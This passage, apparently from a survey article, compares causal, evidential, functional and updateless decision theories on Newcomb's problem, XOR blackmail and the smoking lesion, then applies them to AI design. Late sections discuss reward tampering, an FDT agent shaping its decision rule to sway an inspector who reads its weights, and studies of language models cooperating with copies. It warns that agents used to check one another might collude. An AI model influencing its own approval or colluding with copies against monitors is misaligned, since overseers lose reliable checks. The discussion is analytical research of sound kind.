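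Ellery Eells drew a similar graph in 1982, with a further common cause behind both the decision and the prediction. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its action, so in Eells's graph it two-boxes. Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause, with arrows to both the action and the prediction, so deciding to one-box helps bring about the million.

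Spohn finds the idea easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers 10,000 dollars to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the toxin causes a few hours of sickness. By noon there is no longer any reason to drink. But someone who can settle the matter before midnight should decide to drink, because the decision causes both the reward and the drinking.

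Spohn's decision node plays the same role as D̃, but Spohn removes it before calculating and leaves an arrow from the action to the prediction in its place. He insists that this arrow reflects a hidden common cause, not backwards causation. MacDermott and colleagues keep D̃ in the graph and intervene on it, so they don't need the extra arrow. They mention Spohn's theory as a relative of updateful FDT, and removing the two mechanisms from the reversed chain D → D̃ → P̃ → P does give Spohn's D → P. But all the arrows in Spohn's reflexive model are physical, and a twin's choice in another room is not an effect of the agent's decision, so his argument for one-boxing does not support cooperating with a twin.

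Spohn's argument requires the decision to come before the prediction, but people in Newcomb's problem seem to decide when they are standing at the boxes. Spohn suggests that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discover this when they deliberate, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

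In his August 2026 paper, Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion. The objection is convincing for Neal's own participants, who deliberate only after the predictor has filled the boxes, because an earlier leaning towards taking one box is not yet a decision. It is less convincing for a deterministic program, because the program's code and inputs already determine how any reconsideration will end, and a predictor who has read the code can take that into account.

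### One response or a whole rule

Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent chooses only its response to what it has seen, so their graph has a separate variable for the decision function's output on each possible input. The choice is still updateless, because the agent uses the observation to pick one of these variables and doesn't condition on it. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the agent choose its whole decision rule, which they describe as a simplification.

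Yudkowsky and Soares prefer choosing whole policies, and they say this choice matters only in certain problems with several agents. In a simple invented example, one copy of an agent sees the number 1 and another sees 2. Each names a letter, A or B, and both win 10 dollars if the letters differ. An agent that chooses only its response to "1", and thinks A and B equally likely as its response to "2", values both letters at 5 dollars. If it breaks ties alphabetically, both copies say A and win nothing. An agent that chooses a whole policy can adopt "A on 1, B on 2", which is worth 10 dollars.

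### Eight positions or six

MacDermott and colleagues based their two axes on three that Scott Garrabrant described in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Garrabrant distinguishes eight positions by asking whether a theory is causal or evidential, whether it is updateful or updateless, and whether the agent identifies with a physical object or with an algorithm.

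MacDermott and colleagues (2023) reduce them to six by arguing that the last question makes no difference to an evidential agent, because what the agent does is evidence about what similar agents do in similar situations, and vice versa. So only the causal theories split into physical and logical versions. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory is an awkward case. Dai intended it to be evidential and algorithmic, but it seems to disagree with UEDT about the smoking lesion, so they prefer to classify it as logical-causal.

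Abram Demski, another participant, would instead have twelve positions. He distinguishes agents that choose an action for one instance of themselves, agents that choose an action for all their instances, and agents that choose a policy.

Updateful FDT was already a familiar position in 2023, when MacDermott and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, it had not appeared in the literature. In the exchange they cite, Demski had said that "Updateful FDT is basically TDT", meaning the timeless decision theory that Yudkowsky proposed in 2010. Rob Bensinger replied that the name "FDT" was never meant to cover TDT and that it referred to theories closer to Dai's, but he didn't deny that TDT is algorithmic and updateful. The 2023 paper adds a formula and the recipe of reversing the arrow from D̃ to D.

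### Separating updateful FDT from EDT

XOR Blackmail, the test case for whether this position differs from EDT, comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). In that version, the victim is an automated stock trader, and a possible scandal replaces the termites. The trader assigns a 0.4% probability to the scandal, which would cost it $150 million. The predictor demands $100 million only if either there is a scandal or the trader will pay, but not both.

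An EDT trader that receives the demand expects to lose 100 million if it pays and 150 million if it refuses, so it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares note that perfect self-knowledge doesn't help, because an EDT agent pays even if it already knows that it will pay.

This is an expensive habit. A trader that pays receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is:

0.996 × 100 million + 0.004 × 150 million = 100.2 million

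A trader that refuses loses only 0.6 million on average. An FDT agent compares this with the average loss of a trader that pays, and refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying costs 100 million and has no effect on the scandal.

As with the termites, an updateful FDT agent's choice depends on whether it updates or intervenes first. If it intervenes first, it gets the same two figures as the EDT trader and pays. If it updates first, the probability of a scandal is the same for both actions, so paying costs 100 million more than refusing, and the agent refuses.

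The order matters because, in the logical graph, the agent's observation is an effect of its choice. This puts the agent in a similar position to Hitchcock's crystal-ball gazers.

### Intervening on the theory

Sjölander adds two variables to the usual graph, one for the decision theory an agent follows and one for the agent's subjective model of its situation. He compares the first with D̃, but criticises MacDermott and colleagues for not formally separating subjective from objective expectations. The criticism is fair, because p in the CDT calculation is the agent's own credence that the box is full, while the 11,000 dollars that MacDermott and colleagues give as a CDT agent's expected winnings depends on how often the predictor is actually right. A CDT agent with a badly mistaken p would still two-box and win 11,000 dollars on average, but it would expect to win a different amount.

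To compare theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could set everyone's decision theory, for instance through education, and asks which theory would give the highest average utility. Let x be the 1,000 dollars and z the million. Suppose that agents have correct models and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to one-box. Let c be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when everyone follows CDT, and e the same probability when everyone follows EDT. The average winnings are:

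CDT: x + z(1 − c)

EDT: z(1 − e)

CDT's advantage over EDT is x − z(c − e), which is positive when c − e, the effect of the theory on the prediction, is smaller than x/z (0.001 here).

If the predictor uses only facts that the theory doesn't influence, such as age and education, c − e is zero however accurate the forecasts are, and CDT wins by 1,000 dollars. If the predictor responds fully to the theory, with c = 0.99 and e = 0.01, EDT wins by 979,000 dollars.

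Sjölander also considers theories under which agents should two-box with some probability. The best probability can lie strictly between zero and one if the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises slowly at first as the probability of two-boxing increases. For example, if that chance were the square of the probability of two-boxing, the ideal agent would two-box once in 2,000 times and average 25 cents more than one that never did.

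An FDT agent facing the same problem would use the same threshold, one-boxing if its rule changed the forecast by more than 0.001. But the FDT agent intervenes on its rule as part of its own calculation, whereas Sjölander's policy-maker intervenes on the theory from outside, and the agents still calculate according to their theory. A causal decision theorist could therefore accept Sjölander's ranking as advice to the policy-maker and still take both boxes.

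Sjölander leaves interactions between agents to future work. If the policy-maker could set both players' theories in a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a theory that recommends cooperation would earn each player 2 instead of 1. Physical arrows alone would give this result, because the intervention reaches both twins.

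## What the analysis implies for designing artificial agents

Unlike people, software agents may often encounter exact copies of themselves and predictors that can reliably foresee their choices, because anyone with an agent's source code or weights can copy it, inspect it or run it in advance. MacDermott and colleagues give this as a reason why decision theory is particularly relevant to AI. A designer needs to know what an agent would do under each theory and how the agent could learn enough to follow it.

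### What each theory needs to know

| Theory | Data that would be enough to apply it |
|---|---|
| EDT | Records of what similar agents observed, what they did and how well they fared |
| CDT | The same records from an experiment that assigns actions at random, without the predictor being able to foresee the assignments |
| UEDT | Records of similar agents' decision rules and how well they fared |
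| UCDT | Results of an experiment that assigns decision rules at random |
| FDT and updateful FDT | The effects of logical interventions, which no known experiment measures |

Suppose a developer runs Newcomb's problem with 400 programs that one-box and 600 that two-box. The predictor reads each program's rule and is right 99% of the time. If the developer only observes, the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. If the developer assigns actions at random after the predictor has filled the boxes, 40.2% of the boxes are full in both groups, so programs assigned to one-box average $402,000 and those assigned to two-box average $403,000. If the developer instead assigns rules at random before the predictor reads them, the averages are again $990,000 and $11,000.

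In Transparent Newcomb, a record of one action shows only part of an agent's decision rule. A program that one-boxes when it sees a full box might one-box or two-box when it sees an empty one. The developer can find out by running a copy of the program on both inputs.

Logical interventions are harder. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer could replace the source code on both machines and observe the results. This physical intervention changes both twins, so it gives the same values as FDT. But the developer has to know which systems to edit, and a predictor that forecasts an agent's choice by proving a theorem about its code may not contain a copy of the agent to replace. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how FDT agents could learn what they need to know, and that this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

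### Whether UEDT can replace FDT

UEDT avoids this difficulty, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The smoking lesion is one test of this claim, where they expect the two theories to lead to different choices.

Let the probabilities be the same as in the barometer example, with the lesion in place of low air pressure, smoking in place of the falling barometer and cancer in place of the storm. The risk of cancer is then 58% among smokers, 12% among non-smokers and 24% overall, although smoking has no effect on it. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer costs 100, the values are:

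| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the action (EDT) | 1 − 58 = −57 | −12 |
| Intervening on the action (CDT) | 1 − 24 = −23 | −24 |

An EDT agent abstains, although abstaining does not improve its health. If the lesion L affects the decision rule itself, through an arrow L → D̃, an FDT agent smokes because its intervention cuts that arrow, while a UEDT agent also abstains because it takes its rule as evidence about the lesion.

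*Counterfactuals* asks why people imagine that a different choice would change the prediction in Newcomb's problem but not the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, when both problems seem to involve a common cause. In a mechanised graph, the two cases differ because the prediction is downstream of the decision rule, while the lesion is upstream of it.

According to the tickle defence, even an EDT agent should smoke. Suppose the lesion works by producing a craving, which the agent notices before acting. Nearly everyone acts on the craving, and the few exceptions have nothing to do with the lesion. An agent that feels the craving already puts its risk of cancer at 58%, and its action gives no further evidence about that risk. Smoking is then worth −57 and abstaining −58. Without the craving, the values are −11 and −12, so the agent smokes in both cases.

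Ellery Eells extended the defence to agents with no noticeable craving. According to *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), he argued that a rational agent that calculates the values of its options will start to lean towards one. It can then treat this inclination as evidence and recalculate.

A UEDT agent may smoke even though it does not condition on its craving. If the lesion influences behaviour only through the craving, the graph has the arrows L → craving → D, and the decision rule is independent of the lesion. The risk is then 24% under every rule. "Always smoke" is worth −23 and "always abstain" −24, so the UEDT agent smokes, as an FDT agent does. UEDT and FDT disagree only if the lesion affects the rule in some other way. It is hard to see how it could affect the rule of an agent that calculates expected utilities to choose one, unless it altered the agent's goals or reasoning.

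In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says that EDT and CDT agree about the smoking lesion, and that one needs a problem called Troll Bridge to find a real difference. In that problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning. An EDT agent that reasons by formal proof can conclude that crossing would show its reasoning to be faulty, so it never crosses. Demski says that variants of FDT often succeed. Garrabrant thinks that updateless versions of EDT and CDT differ only for agents whose beliefs do not follow the Bayesian ideal, which he says includes all real agents. *Is EDT correct?* reports a failed attempt to separate logical versions of EDT and CDT, which fits Garrabrant's view that formal examples are hard to construct.

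The tickle defence also affects Newcomb's problem. Demski expects an EDT agent to learn to two-box if it can foresee its own action at least as well as the predictor can, because the agent then learns nothing new about the box from its action. On this view, EDT one-boxes only if the predictor can foresee the agent's action better than the agent can.

For software, a misleading dataset is a more practical counterpart of the lesion. Suppose a company trains its agents to be cautious and also gives them easier tasks. In records pooled across companies, cautious agents do better even if caution has no effect, so a UEDT agent relying on these records would become cautious. It could avoid the mistake by accounting for which company built it. But an updateless agent ignores some of what it knows, so its designer has to decide which facts to include in its starting beliefs. Demski calls the choice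 of starting beliefs a basic problem for updateless theories. UEDT is a good substitute for FDT when nothing affects both the rule and the outcome, or when the agent's starting beliefs include whatever does.

### Finding the decision rule

UEDT, UCDT and FDT all require someone to identify the decision rule variable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which all three of the 2023 paper's authors co-wrote, objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse looking for cheese with or without mechanism variables, but Kenton and colleagues' method for discovering agents finds an agent only in the version with them.

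The objection is weaker against the account of decision theories. The formulas for EDT and CDT contain no mechanism variables. In the other formulas, one could rename D̃ "predisposition" and treat it as an ordinary variable without changing any probability or the result of any intervention. But the designer still has to choose which variable to use, and that choice can change which action the theory recommends. For example, when the predictor compiles its own copy of the source code, a UCDT agent two-boxes if it intervenes on its compiled policy but one-boxes if it intervenes on the code.

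The 2024 paper instead proposes measuring how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues some goal. This measure does not require mechanism variables, but it still depends heavily on which variables the modeller includes.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines mechanism variables more concretely. Its causal model has functions with adjustable parameters, and the value of each mechanism variable is the parameter setting for one function. A second set of equations, which may contain cycles, determines how the mechanisms depend on one another. A mechanism counts as an agent with a given utility function if it responds rationally to every setting of the other mechanisms, usually by choosing a best response. Its behaviour must also differ between at least two of those settings, which excludes trivial cases such as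 an agent that is indifferent to everything.

They use this definition to work out when several agents count as one. In a common type of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" rates highly, while the critic learns to predict rewards. Neither maximises reward, but together they can behave like a single agent that does.

In a neural network the parameters would be the weights, so a designer would know where to find D̃. But two networks with different weights can follow the same rule, so a designer who only cares about behaviour would have to group them together. As in earlier causal games, the mechanisms have no probabilities, so a designer would have to add probabilities before a UEDT agent could condition on D̃.

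### Incentives under different theories

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, and leaves the probabilities of the decisions unspecified. Researchers use these diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to influence. If a path of arrows runs from the decision through some variable to the utility, the agent may have an incentive to control that variable. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021) applies such diagrams to agents that might interfere with their own reward process, and describes design principles that prevent this interference from becoming an instrumental goal.

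MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier incentive analysis, in *Agent Incentives* (Tom Everitt and others, 2021), concerned agents that follow CDT. They suggest using mechanised graphs to extend this analysis to other theories, but do not work out the details. Jørgensen and colleagues have since used mechanised models to study incentives in groups of agents. They mainly assume that each agent plays a best response to the others, and leave for future work other standards of rationality that might suit agents interacting with their own copies.

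An agent's incentives can depend on its decision theory. Suppose an inspector reads a model's weights and decides whether to approve it for use. The model's later actions cannot affect the approval, so an analysis that starts from the decision D shows no incentive to influence it. But the approval is downstream of the decision rule D̃, so an FDT agent would choose its rule partly to influence the inspector.

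MacDermott and colleagues also recommend UEDT as a substitute for FDT in this kind of analysis. This is riskier than using it to make decisions, because a UEDT agent's choice can depend on variables upstream of its rule. The agent trained on misleading records would favour caution because caution is correlated with easy tasks, although caution would not make its tasks easier. An analyst would have to distinguish the variables that the agent's rule can influence from those that are only correlated with it.

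### Evidence from trained systems

Developers usually don't give a learning agent an explicit decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what simple learners do in Newcomblike problems. The agents estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate, while still occasionally trying the others. The predictor knows how likely the agent is to take each action, but cannot foresee which one it will randomly pick on a given occasion.

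In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p receives these rewards:

- One-boxing pays 10 with probability p, and otherwise nothing.
- Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p, and otherwise 5.

Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. But an agent that one-boxes 99% of the time averages 9.9 when it one-boxes and 14.9 when it two-boxes, so it learns to two-box more often. Two-boxing earns 5 more on average however often the agent one-boxes. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy, so the only policy it can settle on here is always two-boxing.

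The occasional random actions work like the experiment a CDT agent needs, because they vary the action without changing what the predictor knows. If the predictor could foresee each individual action with a fixed accuracy, the agent would face an ordinary learning problem, and one-boxing would be the better action to learn if the predictor were accurate enough.

Learners sometimes find the best policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent tries to avoid being in the same city as Death, who has predicted its policy. Bell and colleagues simulated a variant in which the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 trials at each of many settings, and the agents reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. In some other problems, the learners can never settle on a policy. The analysis did not cover policy-gradient methods, which developers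 commonly use to train language models.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that evaluates whole policies instead of actions. With 1 dollar in the transparent box and a possible 10 in the other, the agent one-boxes if the predictor's accuracy a is above 0.55, because 10a then exceeds 10(1 − a) + 1. But the researchers give the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the dependence of the prediction on its policy. The result therefore confirms the calculation but doesn't show how an agent could learn that its policy affects the prediction.

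In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested nine language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and cooperated fully at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of samples when similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

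The switching points are roughly where evidential reasoning would put them. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a model treats the score s as the probability that the other player will make the same choice, and assumes the other player will otherwise make the opposite choice. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 3 − 2s, so the model should cooperate when s is above 75%. If it instead assumes that a player who does not copy it will defect, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, the second more often.

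Other results fit this explanation less well. When the researchers said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to it. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. A score based on coin tosses is no evidence about what the other player will do, so none of the six theories recommends cooperating because of it.

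Even cooperation based on good evidence would not show which decision theory a model follows, because EDT, UEDT, FDT and updateful FDT all recommend cooperating with a twin. A model might also cooperate because it is repeating arguments from its training data, or because it cares about the other player, although Kundu and colleagues rarely found this second motive in the written reasoning. Oesterheld (2019) shows that if an overseer trains an agent by rewarding it according to the expected value of its actions, the agent's behaviour may reflect the overseer's decision theory instead of its own.

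Whatever the explanation, developers who use similar agents to check one another should consider that the agents might cooperate instead. To find out which theory best describes a model, researchers would need to test it on problems where the theories imply different choices, such as Transparent Newcomb, preferably in versions whose standard answers were not in its training data.
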